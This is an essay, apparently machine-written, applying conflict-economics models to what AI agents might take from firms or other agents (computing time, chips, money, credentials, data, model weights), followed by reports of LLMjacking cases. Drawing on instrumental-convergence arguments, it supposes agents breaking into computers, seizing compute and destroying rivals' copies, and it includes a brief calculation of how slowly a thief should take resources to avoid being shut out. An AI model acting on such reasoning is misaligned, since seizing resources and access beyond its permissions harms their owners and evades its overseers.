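# What AI agents would fight over: compute, energy and money against data, code and weights

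## Making, taking and the assumption that a prize changes hands

The economics of conflict studies people, firms and states that can get what they want by taking it as well as by making it. Economists apply the same few models to wars, burglaries, lawsuits and lobbying. The models can also describe AI agents, which are programs built around a trained AI model that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Such an agent could take computing time, money or files from a firm or from another agent. The prize is whatever the parties are trying to get or keep. The standard models assume that one side gets the prize and the other goes without, which fits some of the things an AI agent might take much better than others.

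If an intruder gets into a company's servers and runs its own program for an hour on a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which most AI models run), a company job that was waiting for that chip finishes an hour late, and nobody can give the hour back. The intruder might instead copy a file, such as the weights of a trained model, which are the numbers that make it up and which anyone with enough computing power can run. The company would still have the file unchanged and could go on using it.

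The company may be worse off after the second theft all the same, because part of what a secret is worth depends on other people not having it. But the size of that loss depends on who has the copy and what they do with it. The lost hour is lost whoever took it. (Even this is a little too clean: if the chip would have stood idle, the company has lost only the power and the wear.)

### Guns and butter

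Economists usually analyze such conflicts with production-appropriation models, in which each party divides its resources between making things and taking or defending them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first such model, in 1954. They say almost nobody took it up and the subject developed only decades later, largely through the work of Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

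In this simple model, two parties live under anarchy, which here means only that no court or police force has power over them, so they can rely on a contract only as far as they can enforce it themselves. Each starts with a stock of some basic resource, a mixture of labour and land, that the other cannot touch. Each turns part of the stock into weapons and the rest into something useful, which the survey, following an old custom, calls guns and butter. All the butter goes into one pot, which the parties then contest, and the more guns a party has, the better its chance of getting the pot.

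Suppose two parties each start with 100 units and can turn each unit into either one gun or one portion of butter. Party A makes 30 guns and 70 portions of butter, and party B makes 10 guns and 90 portions. Together they have 160 portions, compared with 200 if neither had armed. A has three quarters of the guns, so it has a three-in-four chance of taking all the butter and can expect 120 portions on average. B made more of the butter but can expect only 40. B will respond by making more guns, and once both sides have adjusted as well as they can, each puts half its units into guns and expects 50 portions, half of what it would have had if neither had armed.

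The rule that turned 30 guns against 10 into a three-in-four chance is the contest success function. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, mostly work with its simplest ratio form, in which a party's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everybody's effort. With *a* and *b* for the two efforts, A's chance is:

p = a / (a + b)

The "guns" can be any costly inputs that the parties choose and that work against each other. Skaperdas and Vaidya count any interaction with such inputs as conflict, and their examples include lawyers' fees and lobbying budgets. In a computer break-in, the inputs would be the time and computing power the attacker spends looking for a way in, and whatever the defender spends to keep the attacker out.

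Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that p can be either the probability of winning the whole prize or the share of it that a party ends up with. He also gives a more general formula, which raises each effort to a power m. When m is high, a modest advantage in effort makes winning nearly certain. If the efforts are 30 and 10, the stronger side wins 75% of the time when m is 1. When m is 2, the comparison becomes 900 against 100, and the stronger side wins 90% of the time.

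The ratio form rules out an equilibrium in which neither party arms, however small the prize. Two unarmed parties each have an even chance of winning, but if one acquires even a single weapon, its chance jumps from 50% to 100%. Hirshleifer regarded this as a crucial flaw, since people do sometimes leave each other alone. His alternative makes success depend on the difference between the two efforts, so a party with no weapons keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. In one of his examples, neither side gains by arming first when the prize is worth 100 to each. He thought the difference form suited situations with hiding places, poor information and a tired victor who has to find the spoils. A computer network seems closer to those conditions than to an open battlefield.

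Data is needed to tell which form is right for an actual conflict, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate one when they wrote. Conclusions about the direction of an incentive are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Fighting is not inevitable even when property rights are not enforced. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, showed that two parties who meet only once may cooperate, although one may dominate the other as they do. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separated the tools of attack from the tools of defence, which the simple model lumps together as guns. Their model can have an equilibrium in which nobody spends anything on attack and every claim to property is secure. The separation suits computers well, because a firewall cannot be used to break into another system.

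One odd result holds in many versions of the model. The party that is better at making butter gives up more butter for each gun, so it arms less and is less likely to win the butter they fight over, even though it contributes more of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive this for the two-party model above.

### What happens to the loser

All these calculations depend on what the loser has at the end. In the survey's basic model the winner claims the entire resource, "leaving nothing for her opponent". A party's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spent on guns. Write R for the prize and add up the payoffs of the two parties. Their chances sum to one, so the total is:

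R − (A's guns + B's guns)

Either A or B takes the whole prize, R, and whatever one gains the other goes without, so the contest over the prize is zero-sum. Making guns uses up resources, so the contest as a whole is negative-sum. Both sides would be better off if they could split R and make no guns.

The usual shorthand for this assumption is a "fixed pie", but the prize need not be fixed in size. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* compares two families of model. In rent-seeking models, the parties compete for some income or favour that already exists, so an extra competitor adds a claimant without enlarging the prize. In production-and-conflict models, an extra party also produces, so the prize grows, and its size depends on what the parties chose to make. In both families, once the prize exists, any share one party holds is unavailable to the others.

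The assumption that a prize changes hands enters through the payoffs, not the contest success function. That function gives the probability that an intruder gets in, and the probabilities of getting in and being kept out add up to one for a file just as they do for a GPU-hour. The economist then multiplies each party's probability of winning by the same prize R and assigns the loser zero. That step is wrong for a copied file, because the owner who "loses" still has the file.

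Two quantities must replace R. The taker's gain (g) is what a successful raid is worth to the raider, and the owner's loss (L) is how much the raid harms the owner. For a GPU-hour that both sides badly wanted, g and L are close. For a file, either can be much larger than the other. A student who copies a company's old source code to learn from it gains something and does the company almost no harm, while a rival who copies a customer list and publishes it out of spite may gain little and do great harm.

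Existing theory partly allows for this. Hirshleifer let the two sides value the prize differently and found that the side with more at stake fights harder. But in his model both sides still want the same spoils, and any share one side wins is a share the other does not get.

### Rivalrous, excludable, seizable

A GPU-hour is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it makes it unavailable to others. A file is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. The distinction comes from public finance, and Paul Romer made it central to the theory of economic growth. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) separates rivalry from excludability, which is the owner's ability to keep others from using a good. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law and the cost of locks.

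Romer's example of a nonrival good is the design for a computer disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. Romer concedes that pure nonrivalry is an idealization, since a design is always stored on paper or a disk. But copying the design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it, which is enough for his argument.

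A resource can be rivalrous or excludable without being both. A space in a shopping-centre car park is rivalrous because two cars cannot use it at once, but in practice it is not excludable, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Program code is excludable but not rivalrous, since any number of people can run it unless the owner shuts them out with encryption, copy protection or a law against copying.

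Neither word quite describes what a thief does, so a third is useful. A good is seizable if a taker can get it into its own control while depriving the owner of it. Another of Romer's examples shows how this differs from rivalry. The ability to add is rivalrous, he notes, because the person who has it cannot be in two places or solve many problems at once. But a thief cannot take that ability away, even if he can force the person to use it. A file, by contrast, is nonrival, yet a thief who takes the only disk that holds it has seized it. Whether someone can seize a file depends on how many copies exist and where the owner keeps them.

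The table applies the three properties to things an AI agent might take. Of these, Romer discusses only program code. The other rows follow from the definitions and describe the ordinary case.

| Prize | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Seizable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Yes | Yes, with logins and quotas | Yes, but nobody can return a used hour |
| Chips | Yes | Yes, with locks and guards | Yes, if someone carries them off |
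| Electricity | Yes | Mostly, with meters and switches | Yes, as it flows; used power is gone |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the taker can pay it back |
| Credentials (passwords, access keys) | No | Yes, while they stay secret | Not by copying; yes, if the thief locks the owner out |
| Data | No | Yes, while secret or under a law that works | Not by copying; yes, if the thief removes or scrambles every copy |
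| Code | No | Partly, with encryption, copy protection and law | As for data |
| Weights | No | Yes, while they stay secret | As for data |

Two of the rows, passwords and weights, cover nonrival goods that are tied to rivalrous ones. A password is nonrival because the thief and the owner can both know it, but it often gives access to something rivalrous, such as a bank balance or a rack of chips. A thief may copy the password only to seize the money. Any number of people can hold a copy of the weights, but each of them needs chips and electricity to run it, and a chip that is busy with one copy is not available for another.

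### Why an AI agent would want any of this

Omohundro (2008) made the usual case for why AI agents would want money and machines. *The Basic AI Drives* argued that systems with all sorts of goals, including harmless ones, would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks even though its goal isn't malicious.

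Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the idea into a general form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of his imaginary machines counts the grains of sand on a beach and another calculates digits of pi, but both could use more chips and the power to run them. Money buys chips and power, and a stolen password may give access to them without payment. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but do it because failing to would get in the way of their other goals.

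This argument about incentives gives reasons why taking chips or money would serve an agent, but by itself it is not evidence that any agent has taken them. An agent would act on these reasons only if it were capable enough to see the opportunity and nothing in its training or surroundings outweighed the benefit.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also challenges this reasoning. It uses decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random, and finds support for only parts of the thesis. Such an agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance and to keep the desires it has, but neither tendency amounts to a general desire for resources. A defender of the thesis can answer that resources are useful over a long series of later choices, so a fair test needs a model that includes actions that put the agent in a better position for those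 choices. That answer seems right as far as it goes, but it means that an agent's reason to seek resources depends on how far ahead it plans and what it can do with a surplus. For example, an agent with a ten-minute task and enough computing time to finish it has little reason to seek more.

The argument also applies differently to different prizes. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that agents have a reason to act quickly, because an agent that gets to a resource early can use it for longer and has a head start in keeping others away from it. That holds for chips and electricity, since nobody else can use the chip time or power that the agent has secured. But copying a file first does not stop others from copying it. The agent would also have to destroy or lock up the other copies, and it would have a reason to do that only if the file were worth more to it when others did not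 have it.

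## How effort changes when the taker's gain and the owner's loss differ

The standard method still works once g and L replace the single prize R. An economist works out how much each side would spend if it knew what the other was spending, then finds the pair of amounts at which neither side wants to change. The examples below are exercises that apply this method to simple cases, not published results. Readers can use their numbers to see the direction of the incentives, but not to estimate the size of any real theft.

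### One raider and one owner

Suppose a raider spends *a* on breaking in and an owner spends *d* on guarding. The raid succeeds with probability a/(a + d), which is the ratio form of the contest success function. A success brings the raider g and costs the owner L, so their expected payoffs are:

raider: g × a/(a + d) − a

owner: −L × a/(a + d) − d

Each extra unit of effort does less than the one before. The raider keeps spending until one more unit would add exactly one unit of expected gain, and the owner stops when one more unit of guarding would prevent exactly one unit of expected loss. In symbols:

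g × d/(a + d)² = 1

L × a/(a + d)² = 1

Both left-hand sides equal one, so g × d = L × a, or a/d = g/L. The two sides spend in proportion to what they have at stake, and a raider with ten times as much at stake as the owner spends ten times as much. Substituting this back gives:

chance of success = g/(g + L)

total effort = gL/(g + L)

For the effect on the two of them together, multiply the chance of success by (g − L) and subtract the total effort:

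net effect on the pair = g(g − 2L)/(g + L)

The raid leaves the pair better off overall only if L is below g/2. The owner's expected loss, which is the chance of success times L, is gL/(g + L), and the two sides together spend the same amount on the fight. The raider's gain therefore has to be twice the owner's loss, not just equal to it, for the pair to break even.

With g fixed at 100, three values of L give these results:

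| Owner's loss (L) | Raider spends | Owner spends | Chance of success | Raider's payoff | Owner's payoff | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 91% | +83 | −10 | +73 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | +25 | −75 | −50 |
| 200 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 33% | +11 | −111 | −100 |

The middle row is the familiar case of a seized good that both sides value equally, such as a block of GPU time. They put in a total effort of 50 to fight over something worth 100. When L is 10, the prize could be old source code that is useful to the thief but that the owner would hardly miss. The owner barely guards it, so the thief usually gets it, and total effort is only 9.1.

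An L of 200 could describe stolen chips that the thief can sell for only half their value to the owner. It could also describe a copied file whose release would damage the owner more than having it helps the thief. The arithmetic is the same for both, so copying does not guarantee a low L.

The last column gives a thief's gain the same weight as an owner's loss. Someone who thinks the gain should not count at all will care only about the owner's payoff, which is negative in every row.

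The mathematics behind the table is old. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) studies contests in which the contenders value the prize differently, including contenders who stand to lose from a transfer, as an owner facing a raid does. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a formula for any number of contenders with different stakes. With two contenders and equal costs of effort, it reduces to the formula above.

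### An even match is the expensive one

The raider's effort peaks when its gain, g, equals the owner's loss, L. In the table, the raider puts in more effort when L is 100 than when it is 10 or 200. When the owner has little to lose, the raider meets little resistance and doesn't need to put in much effort. When the owner has far more to lose than the raider can gain, the owner guards so heavily that extra effort isn't worthwhile for the raider.

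Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found this pattern more generally. Both sides spend more if the side with less at stake comes to value the prize more, but if the side with more at stake comes to value it more, only that side spends more and its opponent spends less.

An owner can end up spending less on guards when its file becomes more valuable to thieves. With L held at 100, the owner's spending on guards rises from 22 to 25 as g rises from 50 to 100. But if g goes on to 300, the owner cuts back to 19 while the raider spends 56, and the chance of theft reaches 75%. Against a raider that spends so much, each unit of guarding prevents less theft than before, so an owner that counts only its own losses spends less on it.

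Total effort, gL/(g + L), is always less than both g and L. When a stolen copy would mean a loss of 10 for the owner, the two sides together will put less than 10 into the contest, even if the file is worth a million to the raider. Similarly, a raider with only 1 to gain will put little effort into a theft that would leave the owner 1,000 worse off, and the owner can hold the raider's chance of success to one in a thousand with an effort of about 1. These limits apply only to deliberate raids. An agent that leaks a file by accident makes no effort to do so, so its low gain doesn't protect the owner.

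These results hold when a unit of guarding does as much as a unit of attack. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) separate how much a contestant values the prize (its motivation) from how much its effort accomplishes (its strength). Suppose the owner has good locks, so each unit of its effort counts for four. The taker's chance of success becomes a/(a + 4d), and solving as before gives g/(g + 4L).

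When L is 100, good locks help the owner more than they hurt the raider. Each side spends 16 instead of 25, and only one raid in five succeeds. When L is 10, good locks cut the pair's net gain from 73 to 42, and the raider has to spend 20 instead of 8 to get a file that the owner would scarcely miss. The L at which the pair breaks even also falls, from half the raider's gain to about 30% of it.

In both versions, the two sides still spend in the ratio g to L. Corchón's equations imply that this holds for any two-party contest in which multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, provided each side's spending is proportional to its effort. In Hirshleifer's difference form, multiplying both efforts by the same number can change the odds, so the ratio need not hold.

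### When both sides make and take

A raid has a fixed raider and a fixed owner. When two firms, or two AI agents working for different firms, each have something the other wants, both have to choose how much to produce and how much to fight. The guns-and-butter model covers this case, but it usually assumes that the winner takes everything both sides produce.

To let the loser keep something, give each agent R units of resources, of which agent i turns G_i into weapons and the rest into output. Agent i wins with probability p_i = G_i/(G_i + G_j), and p_j is the chance that the other agent wins. The loss share λ is the fraction of its own output that an agent loses when the other one gets hold of it. Agent i's expected payoff is then:

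(R − G_i)(1 − λp_j) + p_i(R − G_j)

The first part is the agent's own output, less what it expects to lose. The second part is its chance of obtaining the other agent's output. When λ is 1, the formula collapses to p_i times everything the two have produced, which is the standard model. When λ is 0, the loser of the fight still has all its own output, and the winner has a copy. (The two must be making different things, or a copy would be worth nothing.)

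An extra unit of weapons has a cost and two benefits. It costs the agent a unit of output, of which it would have kept 1 − λ/2 on average if the two are equally armed. It raises the agent's chance of getting the other's output, and it lowers the chance of losing a share λ of its own. If both have armed to the same level G, one more unit shifts the odds by 1/(4G), so the agent stops arming when:

(1 + λ)(R − G)/(4G) = 1 − λ/2

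Solving for G, and then putting the result back into the payoff, gives:

weapons = (1 + λ)R/(5 − λ)

payoff = R(2 − λ)(3 − λ)/(5 − λ)

With R at 100 and λ at 1, each agent makes 50 units of weapons and gets a payoff of 50, as in the standard model. With λ at 0, each agent makes 20 units of weapons and gets a payoff of 120, because it keeps all 80 units of its own output and has an even chance of copying the other's 80.

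An agent living alone would need no weapons and would have 100, so when λ is 0 both agents are better off as neighbours than alone, even though they fight. Setting the payoff equal to R gives λ² − 4λ + 1 = 0, whose relevant solution is λ = 2 − √3, or about 0.27. When λ is above that value, each agent would be better off alone.

That threshold is lower than the one-half in the single raid, where L/g corresponds to λ. In a single raid, an owner who hardly needs the thing being taken barely resists. Here both agents have the same reason to arm, so they are evenly matched whatever λ is, and evenly matched agents put more effort into fighting.

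Some of the difference comes from the model's assumption that there is one contest with one winner. This assumption fits files badly, because two agents can break into each other's systems at the same time and both copy a file. In the model, an agent's weapons also stop its rival from copying, even when the agent has no reason to mind. A possible remedy is to model weapons and fortifications separately, as Grossman and Kim did.

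In this version, each agent divides its fighting effort between raiding the other and guarding its own output, and each raid succeeds or fails separately by the ratio rule. The same steps give each agent a fighting effort of λR/(1 + λ) and a payoff of 2R/(1 + λ)². The table compares the two versions for R = 100.

| Loss share (λ) | Fighting effort, shared weapons | Payoff, shared weapons | Fighting effort, separate tools | Payoff, separate tools |
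|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 120 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 101 | 20 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 83 | 33 | 89 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 71 | 21 | 60 | 32 |

The two versions give exactly the same totals when λ is 1, so separating attack from defence makes no difference when prizes change hands completely. It matters a great deal when λ is near zero. If attack and defence use separate tools and copying does the owner no harm, nobody guards anything, raiding takes almost no effort, and each agent ends up with its own 100 and a copy of the other's. The break-even loss share rises to √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

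Separate tools probably describe computers better, but the exact break-even point depends too much on such details to be relied on heavily. In both versions, arming rises and payoffs fall as λ rises, and the break-even point is well below 1.

The row for λ = 1.5 covers output whose owner loses more than the taker gains, such as a secret that ruins the owner if it gets out. The total loss from conflict is then larger than in the standard model of seizure. An economist would miss this case by assuming that copying information is always harmless, and would underestimate the loss by treating all theft as seizure.

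### Ten thieves after one file

Extra raiders compete with one another for a rivalrous prize. Suppose ten raiders and the owner all value a block of GPU time at 100, and each one's chance of getting it is its share of the total effort. With n equal contestants and a prize of V, each spends:

(n − 1)V/n²

With eleven contestants, each puts in effort worth 8.3, for a total of 90.9, so deciding who gets the prize uses up about nine tenths of its value. The owner could have kept the full 100 if nobody had raided, but now expects to be left with less than 1 after subtracting its own effort.

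Now suppose the prize is a file worth 100 to each of ten raiders, and the owner loses 10 for each copy taken. One raider's success does not prevent another's, so each raider faces only the owner's guard. That guard makes all ten raids harder, so the owner has ten times as much reason to spend on it as with one raider. The owner therefore acts as if a single raid put 100 at stake and spends 25, as does each raider. Half the raids succeed.

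The eleven parties spend a total of 275, three times as much as they would fighting over the GPU time. The raiders expect to gain 500 from five copies and the owner expects to lose 50, so after subtracting what they spend on the fight, the eleven parties are 175 better off as a group. The owner is 75 worse off. Copying leads to more fighting than seizure here, but also to a much larger total gain to offset it.

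That surplus disappears when there are enough raiders. With n raiders, each raid succeeds with probability g/(g + nL), because the owner guards more heavily as n grows. The expected number of copies rises towards a limit of g/L, which is ten here, but total effort keeps growing. A hundred raiders would spend 826 to obtain about nine copies and the owner would spend another 83, leaving the raiders and owner together 91 worse off. In this example, they break even at 45 raiders.

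Corchón describes a method for working out how many people or agents would raid, which goes back to Anne Krueger's work on rent-seeking. Potential contenders choose between joining the contest and doing useful work, and they keep joining until they would earn the same from either. If useful work earns 4, a rivalrous prize of 100 attracts five contenders. The file attracts 40 raiders, because they reduce each other's gains only through the owner's response. Each raider then earns 4, the same as from useful work, so free entry has wiped out the thieves' net gain from copying, while the owner still loses 144.

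This matters more for AI agents than for burglars, because a person who wants more raiders might start more copies of an agent instead of recruiting. The copies still need computing power, and what an agent could earn from other work depends on how scarce computing power is. If it were cheap and paying work were hard to find, the example's figure for useful work would be lower and more raiders would join.

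Raiders who place a low value on the prize stay out in both settings, but for different reasons. Hillman and Riley found that unequal valuations discourage the contenders who value the prize least, and used this to explain why so few parties actively lobby for some political favours. By Corchón's formula, if two contenders each value a rivalrous prize at 100, a third will compete only if it values the prize at more than 50, because the other two already put in so much effort that a contender with a lower valuation would expect to lose more than it gained.

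For the file, the owner's guard deters raiders with little to gain. If the guard is 25, a raider whose gain is below 25 would expect to get back less than one unit from its first unit of effort. An owner can therefore keep out casual thieves while still losing half the contests against determined ones.

The numbers above assume that a copy is worth 100 to each raider no matter how many others have one, and that the owner loses the same amount with every copy. Both assumptions fail for a trade secret. Five rivals who share the secret each have less of an advantage than one rival who holds it alone, so g falls as copies spread. The first public leak may also do nearly all the damage, leaving the owner little reason to guard against the next. The numbers therefore fit something like a useful dataset better than a trade secret.

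### Allies and the division of what they take

When raiders work together, the kind of prize affects how many partners each of them wants. Four allies who capture eight chips get two each, but if they capture a file, each can have a full copy.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups are more effective than large ones. A member of a large group has less effect on the outcome, and gets a smaller share if the group divides the winnings, so members are tempted to leave the effort to others. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, worked out when this is true. In their model, several groups compete for a prize and each member decides how much effort to contribute. The prize may be private, so that the winning group divides it, or public within the group, so that each member enjoys all of it however many members there are, though outsiders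 can be excluded. A stolen file that the thieves keep among themselves is public in this sense.

For a purely public prize, a member's expected payoff rises with the size of its group, because a larger group wins more often, each member puts in less effort, and sharing the prize doesn't reduce anyone's benefit. The expected payoff falls with group size if the prize is purely private and its total size is fixed, because the loss from smaller shares outweighs any saving in effort.

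A large group may nevertheless be more likely to win a private prize. In Esteban and Ray's model, this happens when the burden of effort rises steeply enough, as when doubling a person's effort quadruples the burden. Spreading the work over many members then reduces the burden so much that the group as a whole does more. A larger alliance could therefore be more successful at capturing chips, even though each of its members would have preferred a smaller one.

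In *Groups in conflict*, Mayoral and Ray (2022) modelled which groups would rather fight than accept an equal division. Each group confronts the rest of society, and a leader on each side sets everyone's effort. If the burden of effort rises with its square, a group fighting over a public prize prefers conflict when it makes up more than about 62% of the population. Applying the same assumption to their condition for a private prize implies that groups prefer conflict when they make up less than a quarter of the population. These small groups would probably lose, but winning would give each member enough to make the gamble better than an equal share.

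They tested this on data about ethnic groups and armed conflict from 1960 to 2006. They used oil in a group's homeland as a measure of a private prize, and a country's lack of political and civil rights as a measure of a public prize. Group size on its own had no significant relationship with conflict, but larger size was associated with less conflict where the homeland had more oil, and with more conflict where the country lacked those rights.

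This is evidence that the distinction affects who fights, though it concerns wars over oil and political power, not computers. A file resembles political rights only in that a group can share it without dividing it. The evidence gives some reason to expect that groups stealing chips will stay small and that groups stealing files can be larger. The second prediction holds only if the members don't compete with one another in using the file and none of them passes it on. Each extra member could leak the file, so when its value depends on few people having it, thieves have a reason to keep the group small.

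### Repeated raids, later production and unknown losses

Each of these contests happens once, but real owners and raiders often meet again, and the result of one contest changes what they can do in the next. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that caring about the future can make conflict more likely, because winning a fight may weaken an opponent for years, while a series of short truces would not. A party may then choose to fight even when settling would leave it better off today.

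That motive is strong for chips and money, because whoever loses them has less to fight with next time. When a thief copies a file, the owner keeps its chips, staff and money, so the theft does little to weaken the owner unless the file gives the thief a lasting advantage or reveals how to get in again.

The prizes also differ in what a second raid can gain. A cluster of chips offers new hours of compute every day, so a raider that has found a way in has a reason to return, and the owner has a reason to make a lasting repair. A second copy of the same file gives its holder nothing, so g drops to zero until the owner adds something new, and a thief who returns will be after those updates.

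The guns-and-butter model covers a single period, in which agents produce less because they spend effort on arming. Over a longer time, they also decide what to build. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models a family of producers facing a family of predators over generations. Eventually a generation of producers finds its property so insecure that it does better to build enough defences to deter attack. Generations that do this are secure, but they accumulate productive capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated predation.

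Insecurity can also discourage better production methods. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, reports work by Francisco Gonzalez on conditions in which a country would refuse a superior technology, even for free, because adopting it would put the country at a disadvantage in the conflict.

For information, the one-period formulas leave out the decision to create the file and count only the damage to an owner who already has it. If L is 10 and g is 100, a raid on an existing file appears to leave the pair better off overall. But if the creator needed income from selling access to cover the cost of making the file, thefts might mean that nobody makes the next one. The true L should therefore include any future output that theft discourages. Herschel Grossman modelled the theft of ideas separately, with the creator's choice included.

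The formulas also assume that both sides know L. That is reasonable for a stolen GPU-hour, which has a market price. But the loss from a copied file depends on who copies it and why, and the owner often has to decide how heavily to guard the file without knowing either.

Suppose the taker's gain g is 100 and the owner's loss L is equally likely to be 10 or 190. If neither side knows which, and both care only about average outcomes, they act as if L were 100. They spend 50 between them, and the pair expects to be 50 worse off. If both could find out L first, they would spend little when it is 10 and a lot when it is 190. The pair would expect to gain 73 in the first case and lose 97 in the second, an average loss of 12. Not knowing L therefore leaves the pair 38 worse off on average, because the owner guards the file too heavily when L is 10 and too lightly when it is 190.

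The outcome is harder to predict when one side doesn't know what the other stands to gain or lose. An owner who knows a leak would be ruinous has good reason to hide this, since thieves can infer from heavy guarding which files are worth stealing. A raider may only want to study the file but have no believable way to prove it. Skaperdas notes that when the two sides hold different beliefs about the situation, open conflict can be an equilibrium even though both would have preferred to settle.

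## Computing time taken at a distance

The market price of a stolen hour of computing time can be a poor measure of the owner's loss, which also depends on whether the owner was using the machine and on who pays the bill.

A thief who takes computing time usually leaves the chips where they are and runs work on them remotely, perhaps from another country. GPU-hours can't be stored, so the thief has to use them as they come and loses the supply as soon as the owner revokes access. A thief who has copied a file, by contrast, still has the copy after losing access.

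To keep anything, the thief has to turn the stolen computing time into something that lasts. For example, the thief can mine cryptocurrency, which means running a program that does huge numbers of calculations for a chance at newly issued coins, or sell other people access to the machine.

The thief also has to decide how fast to take computing time. Suppose the thief uses r units of compute a day, and each day the owner has a chance h of noticing and shutting the thief out. The intrusion lasts 1/h days on average, so the expected total is r/h units. If h stays the same however much the thief takes, perhaps because the owner only looks at the bill once a month, the thief gets the most by taking as much as possible every day. If doubling r more than doubles h, the thief gets more in total by going slowly.

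Criminals have long hijacked machines to mine cryptocurrency, a practice called cryptojacking. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google contrasts the "gradual resource consumption" of cryptojacking with the theft of access to AI models, which can run up large charges within hours. The difference is probably because a mining program can use only the capacity of the hijacked machine, while a cloud service may keep answering requests and charging for them until the account reaches a limit.

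### Stolen access to AI models

LLMjacking (from LLM, "large language model") is the use of stolen credentials or exposed servers to run AI models at the victim's expense. Researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Polish article on a Google press briefing. Later in 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day if the thieves used the most advanced models. By 2026, Google had seen actual bills of that size.

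Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had worked on several cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that attackers ran up more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day for some victims, and that some totals reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. These are the largest bills among companies that called in Mandiant, so a typical theft is probably much smaller.

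In one case, a thief sent more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours. The stolen access supplied a resale service called Jet Night, and the victim faced nearly $1 million in charges. If those requests account for the whole bill, they cost about $2 each. Jet Night offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a similar legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers inferred from the gap that the service could make a profit only by using stolen access.

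Some groups in the trade now specialise in breaking in, while others pool the stolen access and resell it. A Google analyst said at the briefing that his team had seen only a handful of incidents at the start of 2026, but a real ecosystem was now emerging.

Some thieves take chip time directly instead of calling a model that someone else runs. An earlier Google report, from September 2026, describes an attacker who started GPU machines at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* (2026) adds that the attacker requested a larger allowance of Nvidia GPUs in the victim's name and kept several large machines running. Google also suspects a group with alleged links to China of running models of its choice in other organizations' cloud accounts, where the companies that sell AI models cannot monitor its prompts.

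### What a million-dollar bill is worth to the thief

The taker's gain (g) seems to be far smaller than the bill. Suppose, for illustration, that Jet Night had 10,000 subscribers. At $60 each per month, it would take in $600,000 a month, or about $6,700 every eight hours. It would need 1.5 million subscribers to take in $1 million in eight hours.

Revenue doesn't include any benefit subscribers get beyond the $60 they pay, which could be large if, for example, one of them uses the model to steal from a bank. But because an unlimited plan charges nothing extra per call, it also encourages subscribers to make calls that are worth very little to them. A subscriber might make a call worth five cents to them that adds $2 to the victim's bill.

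Another reseller, a marketplace called silver.inc, sold access at 40–60% below the normal price while the victims paid in full, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026). LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Google found discounts of up to 97% on underground markets. A reseller that charged by the call would take in 50 cents for each dollar on the victim's bill at a 50% discount, and three cents at a 97% discount.

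The gain from any one account is smaller still if the thief can easily replace it. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account, so losing one evidently costs them little. Replacements may be getting harder to find, though, since ITmedia reports that the average price of AI accounts on the forums Google monitors more than doubled in 2026.

In the earlier formula, a raid's chance of success is g/(g + L), where g is the thief's gain and L is the owner's loss. A thief who gains half of what the owner loses succeeds one time in three. If the gain is 3% of the loss, the chance is about 3 in 100, which seems too low to support a busy criminal trade.

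One explanation is that many raids fail but each attempt takes almost no effort. Techzine reports that Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The count covers only attempts on decoys, so the success rate against real companies could be very low. The formula also assumes that owners know what they are defending. A company that doesn't know it has exposed a key won't try to guard it, however much it stands to lose.

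### Idle chips and busy chips

The bill may also be a poor measure of L. Suppose a company owns 100 GPUs, and an hour of work on each is worth $3 to it. Running a GPU that would otherwise be idle costs 30 cents an hour in electricity and wear. An intruder takes over 20 of the GPUs, idle ones first, and gains $1 an hour from each. The intruder gains $20 an hour in every case, but the company's loss depends on how many of its GPUs were idle.

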